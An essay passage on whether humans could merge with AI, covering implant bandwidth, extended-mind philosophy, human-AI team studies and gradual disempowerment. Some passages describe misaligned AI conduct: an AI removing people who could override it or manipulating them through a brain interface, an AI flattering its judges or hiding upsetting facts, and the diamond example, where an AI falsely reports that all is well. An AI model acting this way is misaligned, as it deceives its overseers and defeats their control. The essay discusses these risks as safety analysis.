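Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, argued in "The Unbearable Slowness of Being" (2025) that people do nearly everything at about ten bits a second. They calculate the rate for an activity by estimating how many different things the person could have done in the time available and how likely each was. They ignore differences that don't matter to the task, such as whether a typist hit the middle of a key or its edge.

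An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about ten bits a second. A Rubik's cube has about 4 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. In blindfolded competitions, players memorise the cube before they turn it, and a champion who did this in 5.5 seconds took in about 12 bits a second. Someone who memorises a shuffled pack of cards in 13 seconds takes in about 17 bits a second.

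The memory feats matter most here because hand speed doesn't limit them. Competitors only have to look, yet their rate is still close to a typist's. This also casts doubt on step 3. The eye's light-sensitive cells gather more than a billion bits a second, but people use very little of this information. Calculated the same way as typing, reading 250 words a minute comes to about 21 bits a second, only twice a good typist's output.

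Zheng and Meister predicted that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about ten bits a second no matter how many electrodes he used, and suggested that he could use a telephone instead. Neuralink's record of 11.32 bits a second is close to that.

The typing method also works for implants that produce words. The table applies it to several of them and ignores their errors.

| How the person communicates | Words a minute | Approximate bits a second |
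| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary conversation | 150 | 12.5 |
| Advanced typist | 120 | 10 |
| Speech implant, University of California, San Francisco (2023) | 78 | 6.5 |
| Speech implant, Neuralink (2026) | 75 | 6.3 |
| Speech implant, Stanford (2023) | 62 | 5.2 |
| Implant for typing with imagined finger movements | 22 | 1.8 |

Neuralink's participant reached 75 words a minute within a week of receiving the implant. The software got about one word in 17 wrong, compared with nearly one in four for the software used at Stanford in 2023. The speech figures come from 江流川 (2026), *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*, and the figure for finger movements comes from Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*.

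Ten bits a second is probably too low. A team led by Christophe Coupé estimated in 2019 that speakers of 17 languages all convey about 39 bits a second. But the team judged how predictable each syllable was only from the one before it, and speech is more predictable, and so carries less information, for a listener who also uses the rest of the sentence. Neither method counts tone of voice, which can turn a compliment into an insult.

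In "The brain works at more than 10 bits per second" (2025), Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski made the broader objection that Zheng and Meister had left out most of what the brain does to control the body. Someone carrying a full cup across a room constantly adjusts dozens of muscles in response to what they see and feel, and hardly any of this is deliberate.

They are probably right about the brain as a whole, but this doesn't help Musk's argument. An AI needs information about what you want and what you think of its work, which people seem to express slowly. Data on how you keep your balance would add little. Even if the true rate were 40 or 100 bits a second, a perfect implant would be only four or ten times faster than typing, while the gap Musk described was a factor of a hundred billion.

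A better reply is that an interface might read the vague thoughts people never put into words. Naomi Bashkansky left OpenAI in July 2026 to work on this at Conduit, a company that trains models to turn brain signals into text without surgery. In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (Bashkansky, 2026), she imagines a morning in 2027 when she glances over an AI agent's work and the software turns every ten seconds of her thoughts into an instruction. The first instruction is about 120 characters long, which works out to about 12 bits a second. This would be convenient, since she wouldn't have to stop and type, but it would be only slightly faster than an advanced typist.

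She expects that by 2030 AI companies will train models that read the encoded thoughts directly, without words. This could in principle be faster than language. Whether it would be faster depends on how much a vague thought contains before someone puts it into words. People often find out what they think by working out the words, and there is no agreed way to measure what a thought contains before then.

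### Lost abilities and new ones

The implants have been most impressive at restoring abilities lost to illness and injury. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, gave a speech implant to Casey Harrell, who has ALS. 江流川 reports that Harrell used it at home for more than 3,800 hours in 19 months, over six hours a day, and produced more than 180,000 sentences. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, adds that Harrell works full time and can use the system without researchers present.

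Neuralink's next product, Blindsight, is also meant to replace a missing ability. It will use pictures from a camera to stimulate the part of the brain that handles vision, so that a blind person sees spots of light. On 3 December 2026, Musk said that the first human implant was imminent (zhangguanghua, 2026, *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon*). Even a rough pattern of spots could be extremely valuable to someone who sees nothing, but a sighted person would have no use for it.

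Sumner Norman, a founder of Merge Labs, believes that restoring and augmenting abilities lie "on a continuum", and that the technology that restores functions today will eventually create new ones. He may be right about the hardware, but an implant that restores speech uses an ability the brain already has. Harrell's brain still produces the commands for speech, and the implant carries them past the nerves that no longer work. An implant that made someone better at mathematics would have no such commands to carry, so its makers would have to know what a more capable brain does differently.

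Neuralink's cursor record is slightly above normal ability, but only for selecting targets on a screen. A memory experiment came closer to mental enhancement. In 2018 a team led by Robert Hampson at Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a part of the brain that forms memories. The researchers recorded what the neurons did when each patient remembered something correctly, then stimulated the neurons in the same pattern during later tests. The patients' scores rose by about 35 per cent. However, epilepsy often damages memory, so the stimulation may have been restoring some of what they had lost, and the experiment did not test whether healthy people would benefit.

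Implants have restored lost abilities, and one has slightly exceeded normal ability at a task most people already do well by hand. The merger forecast depends on implants that make healthy people think much better than anyone can now, and no implant has been shown to do this.

### Bostrom's doubts about implants

In *Superintelligence* (2014), published two years before Musk founded Neuralink, Bostrom argued that healthy people would gain little from implants. He began with the risks of surgery, such as infection, bleeding and electrodes that move. Parkinson's patients with electrodes deep in the brain did worse than other patients on tests of verbal fluency, attention and memory. Someone with a severe disability might reasonably accept these risks, but a healthy person would want a very large benefit in return.

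Arbaugh's loose threads show that Bostrom was right to worry about electrodes moving. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* describes measures the company took to prevent the same problem in its second participant, who could control a cursor within five minutes of connecting his implant. This kind of surgery will probably become safer with practice. Merge Labs and Subsense are trying to avoid deep electrodes. If either succeeds, Bostrom's first objection will matter much less.

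His second objection was that, even if the surgery were perfectly safe, a healthy person could already get most of the benefits of an implant from a computer outside the body. The retina sends nearly ten million bits a second to the brain, and a large part of the cortex specialises in making sense of them. More data would not help people think faster unless the rest of the brain could also process it faster. That would require upgrading almost the whole brain, and Bostrom thought that anyone who could do so would in effect know how to build a human-level AI. They could then skip the surgery, since the computer would work just as well outside the skull.

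Bostrom's third objection is to the hope that people could load knowledge into their brains like files. Computers can exchange files because they store them in standard formats. Each brain develops its own way of representing ideas, which depends on genes, experience and chance, and any one idea probably involves large, overlapping groups of neurons. The neurons active when you think of justice will not match mine, so copying a pattern of activity from my brain into yours would not give you my thought. People get round this by translating their thoughts into a shared language.

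Progress since 2014 weakens this objection for reading from the brain. Neuralink's software learns each participant's individual patterns, and some participants now recalibrate it for about ten minutes a week instead of ten minutes a day. Machine learning can decipher such patterns quite well when it has thousands of hours of examples. But movement is a fairly easy case, because the software can check its guess against a target on the screen, and nobody has a comparable way to check a guess about how someone represents constitutional law.

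Writing knowledge into the brain is harder still. Blindsight's designers can rely on the visual system to interpret stimulation as spots of light, but no known pattern of pulses would teach someone Portuguese. A brain might eventually learn to interpret signals from a new device, much as babies learn to interpret signals from their eyes. Bostrom answered that if the brain is that adaptable, it could get the same information from a screen.

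### Chips in heads and chips in racks

Hanson argued in *No Third AI Way*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that people still could not keep up with AI even if engineers overcame all these difficulties and people could buy a chip that thinks alongside the brain. He was responding partly to Bryan Johnson, whose company Kernel was then developing a brain implant to help people "keep up with the machines", and partly to the sociologist James Hughes, who expected people to extend their brains with AI tools that the original brain would still control.

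Hanson thought that a chip's location had little effect on its economic value. As long as brains do some important jobs better than artificial hardware, employers will pay people to do them, with or without implants. Once there are no such jobs, an employer can rent the same chips in a data centre instead of hiring a person. Factories can produce chips quickly, and the chips can eventually run much faster than a brain and use less energy. People take many years to grow up, think at a limited speed and are easily hurt.

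A powerful AI chip would produce too much heat to run inside the skull. An implant must not warm the surrounding brain by more than about a degree, which limits it to a small fraction of a watt, while one AI chip in a data centre can use around 1,000 watts. For now, an implant can only connect the user to a powerful AI that runs somewhere else, usually on a company's computers. The user has no more control over that AI than someone who uses it through a phone.

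Hanson allows one exception. Governments that cooperated closely enough could reserve certain jobs for people, however good machines were at them. People would then keep those jobs because of the law, without needing implants. There could also be a period in which a person and an AI together did better than either alone. Hanson's argument implies only that the AI could just as well be outside the head during that period, and that the period would end once AI could do the person's share too.

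His argument is only about economic competition. Someone might still want an implant to enjoy music more or to understand an AI's reasoning, even if no employer would pay them extra for having one.

### Three ways an interface might help with safety

Most of the objections so far are to interfaces as a way of keeping up with AI. But niplav points out that Bostrom's chapter is about whether implants could produce superintelligence, not whether they could help make AI safe. Niplav credits a 2021 essay by the writer Robbo with distinguishing three roles an interface could play in safety: enhancement, merger and aid to alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals people want it to).

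Enhancement would make people better at working out for themselves how to make AI safe. An implant might let a researcher hold eleven items in mind instead of seven, or share a complicated mental model with a colleague without explaining it. The researcher would only have to find a solution before somebody built an unsafe AI, not become as capable as a superintelligence. The ten-bit estimate is a weak objection to this plan, because someone with a better memory could have better ideas and still type them at the usual speed. Hanson's economic argument is also a weak objection, since a charity or a government could pay the researcher.

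The main difficulties are that enhancement might not arrive soon enough, and that the people making AI more powerful could buy the same implants as the people making it safe. If both groups worked twice as fast, dangerous AI would simply arrive earlier. Niplav suggests that it might help to give the implants only to safety researchers at first, or to find a way to make people wiser as well as more intelligent.

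Musk and Altman had merger in mind, the role that faces the most serious objections. Niplav argues that most proposals for merging would only speed up interaction between a person and a computer. If an interface made someone twice as good at supervising an AI, the advantage would disappear once the AI became twice as capable. The biological brain would also hold the pair back once the AI could do most of the work better, as it did for hybrids in the earlier calculation.

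Merging would make the AI's goals matter even more. By instrumental convergence, an AI with different goals would have a reason to remove from the system anyone who could override its decisions. If the interface could also write into the brain, the AI might instead try to change what that person wanted. People have a lot of practice resisting manipulation through speech, but none resisting it through their neurons. Merging is therefore safe only if the AI already has good goals, in which case merging is not needed to provide them.

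An interface that only read from the brain would avoid this direct route to manipulation, and reading may be enough for the third role. Developers commonly train AI on people's judgements of its answers. Brain recordings could add to those judgements by showing, for example, that someone felt uneasy about an answer they had approved. The ten-bit estimate applies to what people can deliberately report, but the experiment with sheep showed that a device can pick up information that nobody is trying to send. This role would not require millions of people to have implants. A few dozen volunteers, about as many as Neuralink already has, might be enough to test whether the recordings were useful.

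Niplav doubts that the brain stores a person's deepest values separately from their habits and plans, in a form that an AI could use. An AI that learned to produce the right brain signals in its judges might also aim for the signals themselves, for instance by flattering the judges or hiding things that would upset them. Developers already have this problem when they train AI on ordinary ratings, and more detailed data might not solve it.

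Even so, this role could succeed if merger proved impossible, because it does not require the human and machine to think as one. The volunteers would be teaching a separate AI what people value because they took the warnings about such an AI seriously.

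## 2022–2026: Whether everyday use of AI already counts as merging

Only a few dozen people have Neuralink implants, but a great many have used AI through a phone or laptop since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If using AI already counts as merging with it, the slow progress of implants hardly matters. Kurzweil has leaned towards this view for years. He told Fortune in November 2026 that people had already put language and purpose inside a machine, and called this "a way of us expanding who we are". He added that expanding how we think is "the definition of humans".

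### Tools that extend the brain

Kurzweil had explained the idea more fully in 2017, in a conversation the Council on Foreign Relations published as *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*. He said people made tools to reach fruit on high branches, and machines that extend their muscles to put up buildings they couldn't build with bare hands. He said phones are already "brain extenders". He expected them to move inside our bodies and brains eventually, but he called the difference between inside and outside "an arbitrary distinction".

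Kurzweil is more cautious in his 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, which divides the history of the universe into six epochs. In the fourth, people make tools that store and handle information, "from papyrus to hard drives". In the fifth, they merge their thinking directly with digital technology through brain–computer interfaces. He writes that we are still in the fourth, so by his own scheme the merger itself hasn't started. He expects the fifth to arrive when a computer passes a strict Turing test, which he predicts will happen by 2029. In the 2030s, he expects, people will connect the upper layers of the cortex to computers in the cloud, and AI will then become "an extension of ourselves" instead of a competitor. He told TWiT much the same: "We're not going to carry around a separate part."

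If it is arbitrary whether a device sits inside the skull, the merger began with papyrus. It has to wait for brain interfaces only if the skull matters. Kurzweil could reconcile the two positions by saying that merging is a matter of degree, and that each generation of devices brings people and machines closer. That seems reasonable, but the merger objection then depends on how close they get. People and AI would have to be close enough that AI stops being a separate agent, and nobody would say a scribe was that close to a sheet of papyrus.

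### Otto's notebook

The best philosophical case for counting processes outside the head as part of the mind is "The Extended Mind" (1998), by Andy Clark and David Chalmers. One of their examples is the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape in imagination, which takes about a second, or press a button to rotate it on the screen, which takes about a third of a second. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with an implant that rotates the shape as fast as the computer does. Most of us would count the implant's rotation as part of the player's thinking, so they saw no good reason to exclude the button and the screen. They proposed that a process outside the head is part of someone's thinking if we would call it thinking when it happened inside the head.

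Clark and Chalmers extended this to beliefs with a story about two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps everything he needs to know in a notebook, looks up the address and goes there too. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. They say the same of Otto, because his notebook does for him what memory does for her. The notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts its contents without checking. He also accepted each fact when he wrote it down, though Clark and Chalmers were less sure that this was necessary.

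An AI assistant on a phone meets the first two conditions about as well as Otto's notebook does, and many users trust its answers without checking. It doesn't meet the last condition, because most of what it writes is new to the user. It can also change in ways that a notebook can't, since a company can replace the model behind it overnight.

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa objected that something can be closely connected to a thinker without being part of the thinking. A mathematician may need a pencil to do a long calculation, but the pencil isn't doing any mathematics. This objection has less force against AI, which can do mathematics. But even if Clark and Chalmers are right, their argument is about where someone's thinking takes place, while the warnings about AI are about goals. Otto's notebook has no goals, so Clark and Chalmers could leave them out of the story.

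The trust condition is a problem for anyone who hopes that merging will make AI safe. By that test, an assistant becomes part of your mind only when you stop checking what it tells you, because a user who checks every answer is treating it as a separate and possibly unreliable source. If the AI were subtly wrong, or had been trained to serve someone else, the users who had merged with it most completely would be the least likely to notice.

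### What Kurzweil changed between 2005 and 2024

In 2005 Kurzweil thought that no purely technical strategy would keep powerful AI safe, because such AI would always get round the safeguards of less intelligent people. Hibbard (2005), in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, replied that this was untrue if designers made the AI not want to get round them. Kurzweil also held that AI would reflect our values because it would be us. "But which of us?" Hibbard asked, and answered that it would be the wealthy and powerful first, and the rest of us later if they allowed it. He pointed out that people also build and control nuclear weapons, and nobody thinks that makes regulation unnecessary.

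By 2024 Kurzweil had moved some way towards Hibbard. In *The Promise and Peril of AI*, adapted from his new book, Kurzweil (2024) says we should work on making AI systems safe and "aligned with humanity's wellbeing". He considers research on "eliciting latent knowledge" promising. It aims to ensure that an AI tells us everything relevant that it knows instead of what it thinks we want to hear. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu illustrated the problem in 2021 with an AI that guards a diamond. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the AI may know that the diamond has gone but still say that all is well, if people trained it by rewarding answers that looked right to them. According to a critical review, *The Singularity Is a Mirror* (Morgan, 2025), Kurzweil also argues in the book that developers can train AI to be moral and democratic.

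So he no longer thinks technical work is hopeless, but he still doesn't expect it to be enough. He writes that even the world's best Go player would not entirely follow an explanation of its moves from a program far better than any person, and that we will be in the same position with most decisions of a superintelligent AI. As in his 2014 article, he considers better government and social institutions the most important safeguard. He also wants the powers of AI to be widely distributed, so that its effects "reflect the values of humanity as a whole", which at least partly answers Hibbard's question.

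Kurzweil still claims in 2024 that AI "will *be* us", but he gives a different reason. In 2005 the reason was that AI would be embedded in our bodies and brains. The 2024 adaptation says AI will be us "in an important sense" because it is emerging from "a deeply integrated economic infrastructure". Like his 2014 appeal to phones, this argument doesn't require implants, but it gives much less reason to expect AI to have good values. A deeply integrated economy also produced cigarettes, which did extremely well by the test of market acceptance for most of a century despite the harm they caused.

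Elsewhere in the adaptation, Kurzweil treats merger as a problem for safety. Many governments want to guarantee human control over nuclear weapons. He asks what "human" will mean in such a rule once people have nonbiological additions to their brains, which he expects in the 2030s, and where human decision-making will be when our thoughts run largely on machines. An officer whose thinking was 99 per cent machine could satisfy the wording of the rule but defeat its purpose. Kurzweil now concludes that the distinction between humans and AI is too unstable to rely on, and that we should concentrate on making the AI safe. He is the best-known advocate of the merger objection, yet people who use it to dismiss work on AI safety draw the opposite conclusion.

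### Swords, cars and laptops

In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander considered whether humans and AIs would merge and answered, "not by default". He argued that people have had thousands of years to merge with their tools, and they haven't merged with swords, guns, cars or laptops. A surgeon could implant a sword in someone's arm today, but it would be a terrible idea.

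He argued that AI would be harder to merge with than a sword because the brain is so complicated. Someone with a calculator in their head could think "add 7 + 5" and get the answer, but this would be little better than holding the calculator in their hand. He considered that a brain–computer interface rather than a merger. Merging would mean rewiring every part of the brain until it was unclear in what sense it was still yours. He expected that by the time anyone could do this, AI would be so capable that adding a human would make it worse. He thought a few eccentric rich people might merge anyway in the very far future, and would end up "slightly less far behind the AIs than everyone else".

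Kurzweil could reply that Alexander has looked for merger in the wrong place. If the skull is an arbitrary boundary, a skilled driver has already merged with the car without surgery. The two men partly disagree about what "merger" means. But even if swordsmen merged with their swords in Kurzweil's sense, this did not protect them from other people's swords, and it was harmless in itself only because a sword does not move on its own. A self-driving car is as much a human tool as one with a steering wheel, but its passengers still have good reason to ask where it is going.

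The history of tools is also weaker evidence than it looks, because people do accept devices such as pacemakers and cochlear implants in their bodies when these work better there than outside. Alexander's argument that the human part would soon be a burden doesn't depend on this evidence. Chess players have been testing that claim since the 1990s.

### How long human players helped chess programs

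The IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A year later Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which both players consult a program but make the final decisions themselves. "Freestyle" tournaments, which began in the mid-2000s, allowed teams and any kind of help. Two American amateurs with ordinary computers won one in 2005, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. The same year Arno Nickel, a German grandmaster of correspondence chess, won two games and drew a third against Hydra, the most powerful chess computer of the time. Correspondence players have days to think about each move and generally consult programs of their own.

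By then programs on ordinary desktop computers were decisively beating the strongest players, including world champion Vladimir Kramnik in 2006. So for a few years the human was clearly the weaker partner but still made the team stronger. Programs calculated extremely well but evaluated some long-term plans incorrectly, and different programs made errors in different positions. When two programs gave conflicting evaluations, a person could have both search deeper before choosing a move.

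As the programs improved, they made fewer mistakes for humans to notice. Alexander says that teams of humans and programs had the advantage for about ten years after Kasparov's defeat, and that the human now adds nothing. He expects a similar period in other work, perhaps also about ten years.

Some arithmetic shows why a window like this tends to close. Suppose an AI answers a share *a* of questions correctly, and a person reviewing its answers corrects a share *c* of the wrong ones but mistakenly overrules a share *w* of the right ones. The pair's accuracy is then *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*, which is higher than the AI's own only if *w* is less than *c*(1 − *a*)/*a*. The table applies this to a person who corrects half the AI's mistakes.

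| Accuracy of the AI alone | Share of right answers the person can spoil before the pair does worse than the AI |
| --- | --- |
| 70% | 21% |
| 90% | 5.6% |
| 99% | 0.5% |
| 99.9% | 0.05% |

A reviewer who was useful to an early AI could seriously handicap a later, more accurate one, even if the reviewer's skill hasn't declined. To remain useful, people would have to become more selective about when they intervene at the same rate as the AI becomes more accurate, and its remaining mistakes will probably be the hardest for a person to spot.

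Chess may exaggerate how completely the human drops out. Perfect play by both sides probably leads to a draw, and most games between leading correspondence players now end in draws, so there is very little left for anyone to add. Science and government have no such limit, and they leave more room for argument about what counts as a good result, which a chess player never has to decide.

### Pairs of people and AI outside chess

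Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology looked for the same pattern in other kinds of work. For "When combinations of humans and AI are useful" (2024), they gathered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together, and the full set provided 370 comparisons.

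On average, human–AI combinations did better than humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. But they did worse than whichever partner was better alone by 0.23 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39. The combination did better than people alone by 0.46 on tasks where people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better.

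In one of the experiments, people sorting pictures of birds were right 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. In another, on detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 69 per cent. The pair would have done at least as well as the AI if people had known exactly when to defer to it. The people sorting birds knew enough to recognise the AI's errors, but those judging reviews did little better than chance on their own and apparently could not tell when to overrule it.

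Most of these experiments asked people to make fairly simple decisions. Combining people with AI looked more promising in tasks that involved creating things such as text or images, but these were only about a tenth of the comparisons. The AI systems were also far weaker than those of 2026. The meta-analysis is therefore better evidence about what happens when one partner outperforms the other than about how often AI now outperforms people.

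Trials with doctors used more capable systems. "Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning" (2024), by Ethan Goh and colleagues, reports a trial in which 50 American doctors worked through written descriptions of difficult cases. Doctors who could use the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent for their reasoning, against 74 per cent for those with only the usual reference sources. Access to GPT-4 therefore made almost no difference to the doctors' scores, even though GPT-4 alone scored about 92 per cent.

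The same group got a different result in 2025, when it tested 92 doctors on what to do for a patient after the diagnosis, such as whether to start a risky treatment. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and their scores didn't differ significantly from those of GPT-4 alone. Doctors could make good use of the model on these more open questions, but they still didn't add anything measurable to its performance.

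People without medical training did much worse. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford, in "Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions" (2025), asked 1,298 British participants to work out what might be wrong in invented medical cases. Language models that received the full description named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time. Participants who talked to the same models did so less than 35 per cent of the time, no better than a comparison group who used whatever they normally would at home. The participants using the models often left out important details and didn't always pick the right one of the models' suggestions.

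The participants struggled because they didn't know which symptoms mattered, not because they typed too slowly. Kurzweil might see the information lost between person and machine as an argument for better interfaces, but a faster connection would mainly have delivered more irrelevant detail. An AI that asked better questions might solve the problem by taking over more of the conversation.

### When the user goes home

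In all of these experiments, somebody was at the keyboard. By 2026, a good deal of work no longer required that. AI agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and the user can leave after describing the job.

Users can still check some of the work afterwards. Suppose an agent does in one hour what would take a person eight, and checking the work takes a quarter as long as a person would need to do it. Each hour of the agent's work then needs two hours of checking, so someone who did nothing else could check half of what one agent produced, or 5 per cent of what ten agents produced. They would have to sample the work or have another AI check it.

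Kurzweil has long expected people to step aside in this way. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, a review of his 2024 book, quotes him as writing that "cutting humans out of the loop" will make AI advance astonishingly quickly, because computers are so much faster than people. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is simply how people think now, because if removing the human makes the process much faster, the process was already separable from the human.

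He would probably reply that much of what we call ourselves also runs without supervision. Your heart beats while you sleep, and the answer to a problem can come to you in the shower after hours of unconscious mental work. He might add that by "us" he means a civilization. City dwellers depend on farmers and power-station engineers they never meet, and nobody calls these people an alien force. People build agents to solve human problems and stop using the ones that don't. On his timetable, unattended agents are also temporary, because direct connections to the brain will follow in the 2030s.

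This reply does show that constant attention can't be what makes something part of a person. But your heart can't survive without you, whereas an agent could carry on with its task if its user died. It also runs on a company's computers, and may be doing similar work for thousands of other people, including the user's competitors. In these respects it resembles a contractor. We don't usually think of a contractor as part of the client, however useful the work, and we have contracts, inspections and courts because the two may want different things.

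Being part of us would not make an agent safe either. A cancer grows from the patient's own cells and shares the patient's blood supply, so it is part of the patient by any of the usual criteria, but it can still kill them. The same is true if "us" means human civilization, since armies are part of that and are dangerous too. To judge whether an unattended agent is dangerous, we have to find out what it will do while nobody is watching, and we would do that in the same way whether we called it "us" or "it".

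### Losing control by degrees

Some critics accept that the merger has begun and think this is the problem. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, an article in *The Nation*, warns that as AI spreads into every part of life, people are getting used to a push to digitize everything, including humanity. In May 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to build "tools to augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them". Torres compares this with Altman's earlier hopes of merging with machines and uploading his brain. Torres also asks who would own the computers that digital minds ran on, and expects the very rich to keep that future for themselves.

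The question of ownership already applies to people who only use a chatbot. Otto owns his notebook, but if an assistant has become part of someone's mind in the way Clark and Chalmers describe, a company owns that part and can alter it, charge more for it or withdraw it.

In October 2026 the technology magazine *Futurism* published a more alarming version of the worry. In *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*, Landymore (2026) wrote that we might slowly cede control until we became "empty, waiting vessels for a bot's decisions". He attributed the worry to experts who had spoken to CBS News, but the wording appears to be his own, and the experts he quotes use plainer language. Jay Chooi, who runs a company that evaluates robots in the workplace, put "gradual disempowerment" at the top of his list of concerns and said solving it would take a whole-of-society effort.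 Jan Kulveit, a researcher at Charles University in Prague who helped coin the term, argued that it need not come from any "deliberate scheme or powergrab by AI systems".

"Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), by Kulveit and his co-authors, argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so neither can ignore what these people want for long. Each time an AI does one of these jobs better or more cheaply, an organisation gains by using it, and may lose out to rivals if it refuses. Using the AI also makes the organisation depend a little less on people. Eventually people could be unable to influence the institutions that govern their lives, even if no AI rebelled and every step looked sensible to whoever took it. Sotala and Yampolskiy had warned of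 a similar handover in their survey.

People could hand over decisions to AI slowly enough that nobody objects. If they handed over a tenth of their remaining decisions each year, they would still make 35 per cent of the original total after ten years and 12 per cent after twenty (0.9¹⁰ and 0.9²⁰). De Garis had calculated how the brain's share of a hybrid would shrink as its machine part grew. The human share of decisions would shrink in much the same way, without anyone needing an implant.

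The merger objection doesn't counter this danger, which can arise without a separate agent with alien goals. A society in which machines made nearly every decision would still be a human–machine civilization in Kurzweil's sense. Strengthening human institutions, as he recommends, is a good response to this problem, but it has to take effect while those institutions still depend on people.

So far there is little evidence that this is happening. Landymore mentions students who let AI do their thinking, which some researchers call "cognitive surrender", and hikers who were stranded on a dangerous mountain after following an AI's plan. These cases show that some people trust AI too much, but not that a society is losing control of its future. Deferring to AI can also be the right choice. In the diagnosis trial, doctors would have served patients better by deferring to GPT-4 more often.

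A doctor who defers for that reason still has some control, as long as somebody checks the AI's record and the hospital could go back to human diagnosis if the record got worse. But after twenty years without unaided diagnoses, the hospital might have nobody on staff who could make one.

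## 2023–2026: Enhancing humans while holding AI back

In 2008 Yudkowsky compared enhancing people to upgrading a living bird until it could carry passengers. He still expects enhanced people to lose any race with AI, but he wants to enhance people if governments stop the race first. He and Nate Soares set out this view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. The two argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, so the world should stop trying to build one.

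MIRI's interest in enhancement is older than the book. As MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) records, Shulman was a research fellow there when he and Bostrom wrote a study of choosing embryos for intelligence.

### People who could tell when they were wrong

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people could in principle solve the alignment problem, but that today's researchers are not intelligent enough to know when they have solved it. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who kept mistaking their theories for knowledge of how to make gold. Chemistry developed despite the alchemists' mistakes, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't think humanity would survive a similar mistake about superintelligence.

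Yudkowsky and Soares argue against relying on AI to solve the alignment problem, as many researchers hope to do, because an AI able to solve it would already be dangerous and nobody could check its answer. They would rather rely on people "one or two steps beyond" Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. Such people might notice when they were rationalising, and might eventually expect an idea to work only when it would.

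It is hard to know whether they would. Einstein worked out general relativity from very little evidence, as the supplement points out, but he then spent about thirty years on a unified theory of physics that never worked. Great intelligence evidently doesn't stop someone from pursuing a wrong idea. People more intelligent than Einstein might do this less, but there are no known examples to judge from.

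Yudkowsky and Soares call humans "pre-aligned" because enhanced people would have much the same brains and emotions as everyone else. They therefore accept a modest form of the claim that enhanced minds would keep human values. Their version is easier to believe than Kurzweil's because the enhanced researchers would need only enough extra ability to design a safe superintelligence, not to become one.

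They admit that people could reasonably fear a power grab by such a group. As precautions, they propose raising intelligence slowly, putting the researchers in a well-designed institution and starting with people who are visibly altruistic. The last precaution works only for adults, because nobody can observe an embryo's character. A child whose parents selected it for intelligence might also grow up with no interest in AI.

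Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of wanting to build superintelligence "as quickly as possible" once people are ready for it. They do intend the halt to end and the enhanced researchers to eventually build a superintelligence, but they want to give those researchers years or decades rather than hurry them. The charge of eugenics would be strongest if a government or research project decided which children should exist, and weaker if parents chose for their own reasons.

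### Cyborg horses and the Model T

In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a flat no. They say enhanced humans could no more compete with a superintelligence than cyborg horses built with 1908 technology could have competed with Ford's Model T. They allow that someone could in principle build a cyborg horse as fast as the fastest racing car, but think it would arrive well after racing cars, even if work on it had begun twenty years before the first mass-market car.

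Like the bird comparison, the horse analogy is a good argument against the idea that people can keep pace with machines. It doesn't count against the paper's own proposal, because an enhanced researcher, unlike the horse, would not have to match the machine.

Brains also differ from horses in two ways that favour modest enhancement. Ordinary human biology has already produced von Neumann, so there is some room for improvement without a new kind of brain, whereas breeders in 1908 had no example of a horse as fast as a racing car. Smarter people could also help find further enhancements, which no horse could do. Neither difference shows that people could match a superintelligence, which human biology has never produced.

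Taken alone, the analogy also makes the order of arrival look more fixed than Yudkowsky and Soares think it is. Horses had no say in whether anyone built cars, but people can decide whether to build a superintelligence, and Yudkowsky and Soares's whole plan depends on people deciding to wait.

They also worry that research on brain implants could help AI researchers. To load skills or experience into a brain, engineers would have to understand the "data format" in which the brain stores them. If scientists partly understood this format, AI researchers might use that partial knowledge before biologists could finish the work. Bostrom similarly feared that work on brain emulation would help people build AI instead.

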